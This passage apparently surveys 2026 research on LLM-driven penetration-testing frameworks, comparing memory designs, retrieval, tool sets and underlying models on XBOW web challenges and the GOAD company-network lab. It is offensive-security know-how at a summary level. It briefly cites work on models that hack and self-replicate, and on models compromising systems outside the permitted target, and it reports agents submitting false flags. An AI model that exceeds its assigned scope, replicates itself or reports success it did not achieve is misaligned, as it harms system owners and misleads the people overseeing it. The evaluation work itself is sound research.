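Both studies used web challenges, most of which take only a few steps. This favours single agents, because their records stay fairly short. Neither study included a company network, where an agent may have to keep a password for hours and then use it on another machine. A team's separate contexts should be more useful there.

Redpick's *XBOW CTF Lab*, a page from the maker of a competing tool, lists only eight hard challenges in the whole benchmark, compared with 45 easy and 51 medium ones. Peng and colleagues used four of the eight, but those four still account for 40 of the 130 points. One more flag on one of them would have raised CTFSOLVER's score from 88 to 93.

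More attempts would make the scores more precise, but would not show how the designs rank with another model. Peng and colleagues tested only two of the frameworks with other models on the full set of challenges. With Claude Opus 4.6, CTFSOLVER still beat XBow-Competition, but its lead shrank from 11 points to 7.

Tencent's second contest, in April 2026, suggests that teams of agents can still do well. The group behind XBow-Competition won it with a manager, a solver and an observer, after placing seventh in November with what was effectively a single agent. The observer monitors the work without intervening, so it doesn't issue competing instructions like those that hampered H-Pentest.

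Cairn placed third, although it was the only entry to solve every challenge. Its agents have no fixed roles, and instead take on tasks as needed and share their findings on a common board. Its developers argue that predefined roles merely copy the limitations of human teams. Contest entries can differ in their models and budgets as well as their frameworks, so these results don't show how much the new designs contributed.

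## Memory, tools and retrieved knowledge

Both single-agent and multi-agent frameworks have to store findings and give the model tools, and many also let it look up information. Peng and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 logs from their tests and concluded that poor memory management was the main reason many frameworks failed. Knowledge bases and large tool sets made surprisingly little difference to most scores.

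### Summaries, notes and graphs

A memory takes in the model's messages and its tools' output, and returns text that the framework adds to the next prompt. The simplest memory keeps the full record, so nothing is lost until the context window fills up. This helps plain loops do well on easy challenges. On longer tests, the framework has to shorten the record or store the important facts elsewhere.

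One form of memory is a running summary, like HackSynth's, which a model rewrites as the test goes on. This keeps prompts short, but any detail dropped in a rewrite is lost. Structured notes store each fact as a separate entry, so the framework can add one without changing the others. A shared graph, like LuaN1aoAgent's, also records how the entries relate. The graph gives the model more to maintain, and a wrong entry can mislead every agent that reads it.

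*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory in one framework. The framework uses GPT-4o to attack services on Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, and try to retrieve a file. The paper's duplication rate measures how often the model repeated itself.

| Memory | Successful runs (of 5) | Duplication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 2 | 40% |
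| Interpreted results only | 2 | 49% |
| Running summary | 1 | 69% |
| Structured log | 5 | 17% |

The structured log has one entry per attempt, with its number, the command and whether it succeeded. Five runs are too few to rule out luck, but the ablation was larger. Removing the log cut the number of successes from 59 to 46 out of 70. (One of the paper's other figures is doubtful. On one service, the log is supposed to have cut the last stage from 52 rounds to three, but the rules stop every stage at 30.)

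The log contains no tool output, so it can't preserve a clue from a web page. It works as a list of what the agent has already tried. The experiment is good evidence that such a list prevents repetition, but it provides little evidence about how to keep the findings that a long attack depends on.

### Which facts get lost

The logs that Peng and colleagues studied show several ways of losing those findings:

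| Framework | How its memory works | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| CHYing | Keeps only the ten latest messages when it shortens the record | Clues from early reconnaissance |
| H-Pentest | Starts summarising at 6,400 tokens | Weak clues the agent hasn't tested yet |
| Cruiser | Checks the current message for important facts every sixth round | Findings from the rounds in between |
| Tinyctfer | Lets the model write and read notes | Details the notes leave out, and notes the model never rereads |

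An agent is most likely to lose facts that it found early or whose importance isn't clear yet, such as a name on the home page that it needs only when it reaches a login form.

Tinyctfer's model often wrote notes but read them in only two runs. In one, it read them while writing a final summary. In the other, a note led it back to a line of attack that didn't work, and it wasted many tokens on it. The notes could also be too brief. After one failed attempt, Tinyctfer recorded only that the site had blocked the input, while plain Claude Code kept the site's full reply, which showed what the site had rejected.

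A single tool result can also be too large for any memory. CTFSOLVER has no compression and normally doesn't need it, because its parallel agents stop after 30 rounds. But on one hard challenge, the output of one tool call exceeded the model's context window and crashed the session. To prevent this, a framework has to limit tool output before it reaches the model.

Kimi CLI and Claude Code avoid most of these problems by summarising the older part of the record well before the context window is full and keeping the latest rounds word for word. The documentation for *PentAGI*, VXControl's open-source framework, describes a similar method. By default, PentAGI keeps up to 50 kilobytes of recent messages intact, and it discards a summary that is no shorter than the original.

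### Having the facts and connecting them

The XBOW challenge with two linked flaws tests whether an agent can use what it has found. Peng and colleagues sorted all 30 runs on it by how far they got. Ten runs missed at least one flaw. Another 15, half of the total, found both but still failed. Eleven of these didn't combine the flaws, and four tried to but failed along the way. Only five runs (16.67%) completed the chain.

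Explicit memory seems to help with such chains, but it also preserves mistakes. LuaN1aoAgent's failed run stemmed from the agent misidentifying the site's programming language early on.

A stronger model can make up for a simple memory. XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI all failed this challenge with DeepSeek v3.2 but completed the chain with Claude Opus 4.6.

*Big Enough to Break Out* tested two versions of PentestGPT with an added memory of the parts of a target already examined. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, with a person entering the commands. The newer one ran on Claude Opus 4.8 without human help. On three practice machines, the memory improved neither version's results. It nearly tripled the older version's reasoning time per cycle, partly because updating the memory took another model call.

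The newer version already solved all three machines and never lost track of earlier findings in the way the extra memory was meant to prevent, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit. The older version's failures are more informative. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, the agent had evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a concrete attack idea.

The targets and attack chains in these tests were fairly short. On GOAD, where an attack takes more steps, adding the memory let PentestGPT v2 compromise one more host, so memory may matter more in a company network.

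### How a framework looks things up

A knowledge base supplies facts from outside the test. It can cover vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended, or details the model never learned reliably. Developers fill it with notes on attacking particular services, walkthroughs of practice machines, and standard catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK.

Most frameworks that search by meaning work as follows:

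1. The framework splits the documents into chunks. VulnBot's are 750 words long.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, as in AutoAttacker, and the framework stores the vectors.
3. During the test, the same model converts the agent's question, or the output of a tool, into a vector. The framework finds the chunks with the most similar vectors.
4. In some frameworks, a second model ranks these chunks again and removes the less relevant ones. The best go into the agent's prompt.

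Similarity search can confuse two versions of a program, so PentestAgent looks up exploits by exact name and version, and CyberStrikeAI combines both kinds of search.

Li and colleagues measured how badly similarity of meaning can work for exact names. GPT-4o often invented names of modules in Metasploit, a widely used collection of security tools. The researchers took 78 invented names and tried to find the real module the model had meant. Searching by meaning succeeded for only 5%, while comparing the spelling succeeded for 38%. They define the similarity of two names *x* and *y* as

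$$\text{sim}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{d(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)},$$

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into the other, and |*x*| is the length of *x*. "Scaner" and "scanner" differ by one character out of seven, so their similarity is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

The best method compared only the last part of each name, which usually describes what the module does, and succeeded for 52%. Without this correction, the framework succeeded in 50 of 70 runs instead of 59.

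### Six frameworks without their knowledge bases

Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six frameworks and ran them again on the same 22 challenges:

| Framework | Score with knowledge base (of 130) | Score without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
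| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |

They count LuaN1aoAgent, CyberStrikeAI and Cruiser as clear improvements and conclude that knowledge bases often do harm. Most of these results are too weak to support those conclusions, because chance alone could easily account for a difference of six or seven points, and only Cruiser's gain is much larger. The other five frameworks gained an average of 0.8 points, so on the whole their knowledge bases made no measurable difference.

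One reason is that the agents hardly used them. LuaN1aoAgent looked something up in 22 of its 44 runs, usually just once, and Cruiser did so in nine.

Cruiser's knowledge base contained example passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it couldn't get past simple login pages. Without the examples, it found the right user name and password through its own testing. This plausibly explains much of the improvement, though perhaps not all of it. To account for all seven additional flags, the examples would have had to spoil most of the nine runs in which Cruiser looked something up.

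The other frameworks also retrieved text that didn't fit the target. On one easy challenge, XBow-Competition and CTFSOLVER retrieved notes about a weakness in login tokens, but the real flaw was in a form. Both eventually dropped the idea, but only after XBow-Competition had spent a long time on it.

Relevant text could also mislead the agent if it was incomplete. In one hard challenge, which involved an unusual form of cross-site scripting, the agent retrieved notes on cross-site scripting that didn't cover that form. After several failed attempts, it decided that the flaw must be something else. Advice that covers only the common cases can therefore be worse than none, because when it fails, the agent may rule out the correct diagnosis.

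Known vulnerabilities are the exception. One of the easy challenges uses a web server with a published flaw. In 25 of 30 runs, the agent matched the server's version to the right vulnerability, usually as soon as it saw the version number. But it exploited the flaw successfully in only eight runs. In most of the others, it could read files from the server but never went on to run commands on it.

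CTFSOLVER accounts for two of the eight. Its library of ready-made tests includes a script for this flaw, and without the library CTFSOLVER failed both times. Those two failures explain the whole drop in its score. The script worked because it matched the target exactly and supplied the step that the model kept missing. The framework also ran the script automatically.

Such a library helps only with the flaws its developers have added. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend updating it continually as new vulnerabilities appear.

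### Three ways to provide tools

A tool interface takes a request from the model and returns the result. In a direct function call, the framework describes each tool and its inputs to the model. The model replies with a structured request, which the framework runs. PentAGI, for example, has more than 20 security tools in isolated containers. By default, it limits each main agent to 100 tool calls and each supporting agent, such as the planner, to 20.

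Tool descriptions take up room in the prompt. In SickHackShark, they use about 7,000 tokens, which the framework may resend with every call. Each tool is also tied to the framework that defines it, so developers can't easily reuse it elsewhere.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, separates tools from the assistants that use them. The tools run on a server, and any compatible assistant can connect to it and call them through a common interface. For example, the open-source server HexStrike-AI gives assistants such as Claude and Copilot access to more than 150 security tools, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. Separate servers can also restrict what an agent may do. PTfusion puts its reconnaissance and attack tools on different servers, so the reconnaissance agent has no access to the attack tools.

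Even with a common interface, the model still has to choose among 150 tools. Packaged skills reduce the number of choices by combining several steps into one. The framework first shows the model only a short description of each skill, then loads the full instructions when the model selects it. The skills in PentestGPT v2 and the prepared actions in CHECKMATE work similarly. They save the model from working out a routine procedure each time, but a skill that doesn't fit the target is no more useful than a badly chosen retrieved document.

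### What happened with fewer tools

CyberStrikeAI can offer its model 115 tools. Peng and colleagues cut the set to 30, and its score fell only from 58 to 55:

| Tool set | Easy flags (of 18) | Medium flags (of 18) | Hard flags (of 8) | Points (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 tools | 16 | 7 | 1 | 58 |
| 30 tools | 14 | 9 | 0 | 55 |

With the smaller tool set, the agent wrote its own Python code to replace missing tools. Python's share of tool calls rose from 11% on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones, where the agent captured two more flags than the full version. It captured none on the hard challenges, and the researchers conclude that general scripting could no longer make up for specialised tools at that level. The evidence for this is thin, because the full version captured only one hard flag in eight attempts.

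An agent with many tools can also overlook the right one. On one medium-difficulty challenge, the full version had a tool made for that kind of flaw but never called it. It spent most of its rounds on general-purpose tools and failed.

PentestGPT v2's tool layer, which also checked requests and organised the output, raised the system's XBOW score by 14 percentage points. The CyberStrikeAI experiment changed only the number of tools, so its results don't necessarily conflict with that gain.

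Restricting how a model works can also hurt its performance. Tinyctfer requires its model to test vulnerabilities through Python scripts, even when one terminal command would do. For each attempt, the model must write a script, run it and read its output, and a programming error can spoil the attempt. Plain Claude Code, which works directly in the terminal, did at least as well as Tinyctfer.

### False success

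An agent can also fail by stopping too early. Peng and colleagues report that eight of the 13 frameworks produced a flag that wasn't real on at least one challenge. However, their detailed list includes only six of these frameworks, with 28 cases among the 286 combinations of framework and challenge.

Most cases were misjudgements by the model. On one medium challenge, several frameworks found an encoded string on the home page, decoded it into a phrase in curly brackets and submitted it as the flag. CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition made false reports on this challenge even with better models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 respectively.

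In other cases, the surrounding software was at fault. The program in sub-agent-autopt searched the model's messages for text in the format of a flag. It found an example flag the model had written and ended the test, even though the model hadn't claimed success.

A false flag can also make an agent fail after it has made good progress. In its failed run on the challenge with two linked flaws, SickHackShark had already worked out the key part of the chain. It then uploaded a test string that looked like a flag and, when the site displayed the string, mistook it for the real flag.

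A client's system has no preset flag to check against, so the same mistake there could end a test early or put a nonexistent flaw in the report.

The remedy is to have something other than the agent check its claims. The newer PentestGPT has a controller, written in ordinary code, that accepts an observation only if it exactly matches part of a tool's real output. This would have stopped the error in sub-agent-autopt, but not the decoded phrase, which could come from a real tool and still not be the flag. Catching that kind of error requires a validator that tests what the finding means, for example by repeating the attack and checking its effect, as MAPTA's validation agent does.

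A second model isn't automatically an independent check. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied a system whose validator and acting agent use the same model. An outside model rated the validator's explanations for caution on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.92 for failed steps and 0.70 for successful ones, but they don't measure how often the validator's verdicts were wrong.

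In the logs, however, the validator sometimes wrongly concluded that a step had worked because a new file had appeared, a process had started or a command had merely repeated some text. Such an error can spread to later tasks, because the framework saves what it has learned after each task and uses it to plan the next.

### Where multi-stage agents got stuck

Lohrasbi and colleagues also looked for the main obstacle in each attack. In two scenarios on a simulated company network, the agent had to obtain login details and move between machines. In one mode, an expert divided the attack into tasks. In the second, the model was given a general objective and chose the tasks itself. In the third, it also had to explore the network and decide everything as it went.

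The researchers chose the best run for each combination of model, scenario and mode, and five language models judged what had held it back. The table covers the four models with the most complete results. The last column shows how often a judge found that the agent never usefully changed its approach.

| Scenario | Who planned the tasks | Main obstacle | No useful change of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
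| First | Expert | Carrying out actions | 5 of 20 |
| First | Model | Planning | 15 of 20 |
| First | Model, with full autonomy | Mostly planning | 20 of 20 |
| Second | Expert | Planning and recovery | 20 of 20 |
| Second | Model | Carrying out actions | 20 of 20 |
| Second | Model, with full autonomy | Planning | 12 of 15 |

In the first scenario, an expert's task list largely removed the planning problem, and the remaining mistakes were in commands and tool use. The list did not do this in the second scenario, where no agent reached the last three of the expert's ten tasks.

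A common cause of failure was an assumption that the agent never checked. For instance, it might assume that login details from one part of the network would work in another. When they failed, it tried the same details with a different tool, which looked like a new approach but couldn't succeed. In one run of the first scenario, however, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on one way of obtaining passwords, switched to another and reached the objective.

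The study uses only the best runs, so it can't show how common each obstacle is. No human checked the judges' diagnoses, and the judges often disagreed. Still, in 124 of 145 judgements (86%), they found that the validator or another part of the framework had contributed to the problem. The study didn't test a different validator, so it is unclear how many of these runs would have succeeded with a better one.

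## How much of the success comes from the underlying model

Developers usually test a new framework on the best model they can get, so a record score may be due more to the model than to the framework's design. To separate the two effects, researchers can run several models in the same framework, or compare a specialised framework with a general coding agent that uses the same model.

### Five frameworks with four models

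Before building PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues ran five older frameworks with GPT-4o, the generation of models that most of their developers had in mind, and with three newer models. They report the best of three trials:

| Framework | XBOW, GPT-4o | XBOW, Gemini 3 Flash | XBOW, Claude Sonnet 4 | XBOW, GPT-5 | Machines of 13, GPT-4o / GPT-5 | GOAD hosts of 5, GPT-4o / GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
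| PentestGPT | 27% | 36% | 39% | 42% | 5 / 7 | 0 / 1 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 35% | 37% | 40% | 4 / 7 | 0 / 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 42% | 46% | 49% | 6 / 7 | 0 / 1 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 44% | 46% | 45% | 6 / 8 | 0 / 1 |
| Cochise | 34% | 39% | 39% | 43% | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the frameworks' XBOW scores by 6 to 15 percentage points, with an average of 11. That is nearly as much as the 12-point gap between the best and worst frameworks with GPT-4o. The lowest score with GPT-5 was slightly higher than the highest score with GPT-4o.

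Deng and colleagues conclude that the older frameworks mostly made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Summaries saved space in short context windows, separate roles helped models that couldn't follow long instructions, and retrieval supplied knowledge of security tools that newer models already have. If so, better models should need these aids less, and the frameworks' scores should move closer together.

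As evidence, they report that the gap between the best and worst XBOW scores fell from 44% with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5. But these figures are percentages of the lowest score, which rose from 27% to 40%. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to 9, and it was 11 in their later test with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning. (That test left out Cochise, but Cochise never had the highest or lowest XBOW score.) The three-point drop is about three challenges, and scores varied by two or three points between trials, so there is little sign of convergence here.

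The gap between frameworks didn't narrow on the 13 practice machines either. The paper says the range narrowed from 4–6 machines solved with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5, but this leaves out Cochise, which solved only four with either model. With Cochise included, the range widened from 4–6 to 4–8.

The plain loop from the v2 ablation is better evidence for the claim. With GPT-5.2, it scored 54% on XBOW and the four older frameworks averaged 55%, so their designs added almost nothing on this benchmark. Frameworks had helped older models much more, as PentestGPT did with GPT-4 and VulnBot did with Llama. But those tests used other targets, and Deng and colleagues did not run the plain loop with GPT-4o, so nobody has directly measured the decline in how much frameworks help.

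The gap between frameworks can also persist after their average benefit has gone, because a bad design can hold a strong model back.

### Changing the model inside a framework

Peng and colleagues ran their highest-scoring framework, CTFSOLVER, and the single-agent XBow-Competition with five models each, on the same 22 web challenges as in their main test:

| Underlying model | XBow-Competition (of 130) | CTFSOLVER (of 130) |
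|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77 | 88 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, reasoning version | 68 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 |

Changing the model changed the score by up to 44 points for the XBow-Competition framework and up to 32 for CTFSOLVER. With the same model, the two frameworks scored 7 to 23 points apart. The model therefore mattered more than the framework in this test, but both frameworks were among the best of the 13, which ranged from 18 to 88 points when all ran on DeepSeek v3.2.

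The table also shows that the rankings of models and frameworks depend on how they are paired. CTFSOLVER was ahead with four of the models but ten points behind with Gemini. Gemini came second in XBow-Competition but fourth in CTFSOLVER, behind both DeepSeek versions.

Peng and colleagues attribute Gemini's lower score in CTFSOLVER mainly to the framework's limit of 30 rounds per parallel agent. Gemini often chose the right path but ran out of rounds before completing the attack. It captured three hard flags in XBow-Competition and none in CTFSOLVER.

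In XBow-Competition, GPT-5.2 sometimes ended a run after about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds, when it had barely explored the target. The framework stops whenever the model replies without calling a tool. In CTFSOLVER, GPT-5.2 kept requesting summaries of its progress without resuming the attack. It also reported false flags in both frameworks.

A framework could easily prevent some of these losses by asking the model to continue instead of ending the run at the first reply without a tool call. GPT-5.2 captured half of the possible flags in XBow-Competition, but solved about 80% of the full XBOW benchmark in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The full benchmark has a smaller share of hard challenges, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

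A stronger model can also use parts of a framework that a weaker one doesn't. On one hard challenge, Claude Opus 4.6 handed a cross-site scripting attack to XBow-Competition's sub-agent, which succeeded in a fresh context. DeepSeek v3.2 had never called that sub-agent, so a test with DeepSeek alone would have made the sub-agent look useless.

### General coding agents as a baseline

In tests by Peng and colleagues, plain Kimi CLI and Claude Code scored 72 and 69 points, beating nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. XBow-Competition scored only five points more than Kimi CLI, which it is built on, and Tinyctfer scored one point less than Claude Code, differences so small that they could be due to chance.

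In July 2026, Dhakal and colleagues extended the comparison to all 104 XBOW challenges. They gave Codex its standard prompt and no planner, search tree or knowledge base, and ran the benchmark twice with each of three OpenAI models. They planted a new flag for every run so that a model couldn't submit a memorized one, though it could still use a memorized solution.

| Model in Codex | Mean score | Solved in at least one of two runs | Average cost of a full run |
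|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | $27.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | $69.53 |

Newer models added 25 points without any change to the agent's design. The spending limit per challenge also rose, from $0.75 for GPT-5 to $5 for GPT-5.5, but this explains little of the gain. GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges at a cost of $0.75 or less each, while GPT-5 solved 81 in its two runs combined.

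The GPT-5.5 result is higher than most earlier scores on this benchmark, including AWE's 51.9%, MAPTA's 76.9%, PentestGPT 1.0's 86.5% and the 91% that PentestGPT v2 reached with Claude Opus 4.5. Those frameworks may still have helped the older models they ran on, but the result shows how quickly a better model can make up for their advantage.

Specialised frameworks keep a small lead over Codex when both use the same model. With GPT-5, MAPTA is 9.6 points ahead, though it used a higher reasoning effort than Codex. With GPT-5.2, Dhakal and colleagues report a 5.2-point lead for PentestGPT v2, but they compare its best trial (85%) with Codex's mean. PentestGPT v2's mean was 83%, which reduces the lead to about three points. On their scale, systems within five points of each other are practically comparable.

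Even these leads are uncertain, because the researchers took the frameworks' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the frameworks. They also had to repair about 40 of the challenges, so the versions they tested may differ from the earlier ones.

Putting the studies together gives seven results for GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark:

| Software around GPT-5.2 | XBOW score |
|---|---|
| AutoPT | 50% |
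| Original PentestGPT | 53% |
| Plain loop from the v2 ablation | 54% |
| VulnBot | 56% |
| PentestAgent | 61% |
| Codex | 80% |
| PentestGPT v2 | 85% |

Codex scores 26 points higher than the plain loop, though neither has security-specific parts. PentestGPT v2 therefore gains 31 points over the plain loop but only three to five over Codex. The ablation shows that v2's parts improved a simple agent, but not that they would add 31 points to a good one.

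Memory may explain part of the difference between the two baselines. The plain loop keeps only the most recent part of the record, while commercial coding agents generally have better ways of shortening it. Codex may also have had a larger budget. With GPT-5.2, it averaged $0.49 per challenge, compared with a median of $0.18 for v2. Expensive failures raise an average more than a median, so v2's real saving is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

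### Coding agents are frameworks too

A general coding agent includes a control loop, tools and memory, and its developers have made many of the same choices as the developers of a specialised framework. Dhakal and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi. Codex solved 70 challenges per run, OpenCode an average of 55.5 and Pi 52. The 17-point gap between Codex and Pi is larger than either specialised framework's lead over Codex.

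OpenCode and Pi cost less than half as much because they stopped sooner on many challenges. This saved money on hopeless attempts but left fewer chances to recover from an early mistake. OpenAI designed Codex for its own models, and all the runs used those models, so the ranking might change with another company's models.

Security advice in the prompt didn't help Codex solve more challenges. With GPT-5, it solved 70 per run with its standard prompt, 61 with a detailed security prompt, and 64 with another security prompt that replaced the standard one. Both security prompts also cost more to run. Two runs per prompt are too few to prove that the advice did harm, but the results make it unlikely that a specialised framework gains much from its prompts alone.

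*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap between coding agents on a harder kind of security task. With the same Claude models, prompts, tools and number of calls, Claude Code solved 31 of 70 tasks and OpenCode solved 20. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.035), but on 20 of the tasks, OpenCode solved six and Claude Code solved five.

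In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) compared five frameworks on 33 challenges from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks. They ran every framework on the same mid-level model, because a stronger one would have solved the easy challenges in all of them and hidden the differences. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15. Mistral's coding agent and a small framework the researchers had generated with a model's help each solved 10, and CAI, a specialised security framework, solved 7.

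Some of the researchers had developed CAI, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But CAI stops after 100 turns or $10 of spending, which may explain part of its deficit. It was also the cheapest of the five.

The frameworks solved partly different challenges. Four of them running in parallel solved 17 in total, and 19 when they could share findings on a common board. This cost about as much as running Claude Code alone. The two extra challenges are weak evidence that the board helps, but the results are a good reason to try several frameworks on a difficult target.

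### PentestGPT's redesign

PentestGPT itself now uses general coding agents. Its official repository, *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*, describes a version in which Claude Code or Codex does the work in three stages. For contest challenges, the stages are reconnaissance, exploitation and a written walkthrough. For penetration tests, they are finding the target's systems, identifying vulnerabilities and writing a report. The coding agent chooses and runs the tools, and the framework passes each stage's findings to the next. The 2023 design, with its three modules and task tree, remains available as an interactive option for people who want to run the test themselves.

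Around July 2026, the developers tested whether the three stages helped by comparing them with a single call to the same coding agent, using one prompt that combined the instructions for all the stages. They ran both versions on ten medium and hard XBOW challenges.

| Model | Three stages (of 10) | Single call (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
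| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 | 4 |
| Total (of 40) | 21 | 22 |

The single call did as well overall as the stages, and with the two OpenAI models it used about 40% fewer tokens. The stages clearly helped only Claude Sonnet, which ran out of time without them. A difference of two challenges could easily be luck, but the results don't justify using the stages on targets like these.

The developers now maintain only the newer framework with a supervisor and an executor. *Big Enough to Break Out* describes one round of its work:

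1. The supervisor reads a short view of the test so far. It selects an open task, or proposes one new task and selects that.
2. A controller, written in ordinary code, checks the decision and assigns the task. Tasks have six types: discover, enumerate, test, exploit, verify and recover.
3. The executor carries out the task and returns its result with evidence.
4. The controller checks the evidence and saves it in a database.

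Both models start a fresh session each time, so the database is the only lasting memory. The supervisor is shown all open tasks but normally only four recently closed ones and six recent observations, so it can repeat earlier discoveries. In the developers' run on Enigma, a Hack The Box machine, the supervisor kept mapping the target and never chose an exploit task. They blamed this on dividing the work into too many small tasks rather than on a lack of memory.

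This framework solved three practice machines in the study. The older, interactive PentestGPT finished only one of them, although it completed about half of the sub-tasks on the other two. The model, the framework and the operator's role all changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

### Longer attacks on company networks

Most of these results come from short web challenges, where an agent needs little planning. GOAD is a better test of whether current models can also manage a long attack by themselves.

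In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) reduced their framework to 630 lines of code. The planner and executor can now both save findings and compromised accounts in a shared store. Happe and Cito ran the framework five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. Every run took over at least one of GOAD's three domains, and three of the five runs with each model took over all three.

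In January 2025, Cochise had compromised only one to three user accounts per run. The new results also exceed those of the best older frameworks, which compromised two GOAD hosts, and of PentestGPT v2, which compromised four. The one host v2 missed was the central domain's controller, which an agent has to control to take over all three domains.

The average cost of compromising an account also fell, from $17.47 in 2025 to $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini. Gemini cost about a twelfth as much per hour as Opus, although Opus found accounts more than twice as fast.

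Better models are the most likely explanation for the improvement. Happe and Cito attribute the framework's offensive ability to the model rather than to their small program. But they also changed the framework and did not run the new version with the old models, so the shared store may have contributed. They also note that GOAD now leaves little room to measure further progress.

Some planning support still seems necessary. In pilot runs on GOAD, Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent with no special memory for long tasks. It managed an initial attack but never reached a multi-stage compromise. They caution that they tested only one combination of model and framework at one point in time, and they expect models to need less support as they improve.

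PentestGPT v2's search and memory improved results on GOAD, and Incalmo improved results on simulated company networks. Both tests used models older than Opus 4.7, however, so the benefit may well be smaller now.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, October 2026) reports that a framework greatly helps newer models, but its scoring favours the framework. Dos Santos's framework, NeuroSploit, covered 96% to 100% of the listed attack techniques on GOAD when run with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Three Claude Opus models with only a command line covered 21% to 54%.

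NeuroSploit has 22 agents written for particular Active Directory tasks, which closely match the 14 scoring categories. A model that finds one working route through the network doesn't need to demonstrate the other techniques. The result is good evidence that a framework can make a test more thorough, which clients want, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't take over the network without it.

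Happe and Cito give other reasons to keep a framework. It can help small models that a company runs on its own computers for privacy, make separate runs easier to compare, and block dangerous actions. These benefits could last even if the strongest models no longer need help with planning.

### Measuring what a model can do

A success rate belongs to a model and a framework together. If *s*(*m*, *f*) is the true success rate of model *m* in framework *f*, then testing the model in a set of frameworks *F* gives only a lower limit on its ability *A*:

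$$A(m) \geq \max_{f \in F} s(m, f).$$

An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 on XBOW with only AutoPT and VulnBot would conclude that it could solve at least 56% of the challenges. Adding Codex with the same model raises this lower bound to about 80%, and PentestGPT v2 raises it a little further. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the framework stopped it too early, lost its findings or restricted its tools.

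*CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, tests eleven models in four coding agents and states that its scores reflect both the model and the agent. The top four models score within three points of each other, so a different coding agent could plausibly change their order. The benchmark also counts a refusal to attempt a task as a failure, so a score can understate a model's ability.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) used general-purpose frameworks without tuning them to its tasks, and says better frameworks might raise both the hacking and replication rates.

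Research on programming supports the same point. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in a standard framework and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a study in which changing the framework sometimes affected scores more than changing the model, and reversed the models' ranking.

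The effect isn't always so large. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that switching frameworks changed a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a less efficient framework can solve fewer tasks when the budget is limited.

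To compare models, evaluators need to test them all in the same framework, and preferably repeat the comparison in others, since the ranking of Gemini and DeepSeek reversed between XBow-Competition and CTFSOLVER. To judge how dangerous a model could be, they need the strongest framework available and a generous budget, because an attacker would not choose a weak framework. Even then, the estimate can become outdated if someone later builds a better framework for the same model.

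Dhakal and colleagues recommend comparing a new framework with a general coding agent that uses the same model, over repeated runs, and reporting the full costs.

Frameworks also affect whether an agent stays within its assignment. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily models compromise systems outside the permitted target. The measured tendency to do so could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the framework and system prompt it uses in its products. This result applies only to that evaluation, but a safety test run in one framework may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another.
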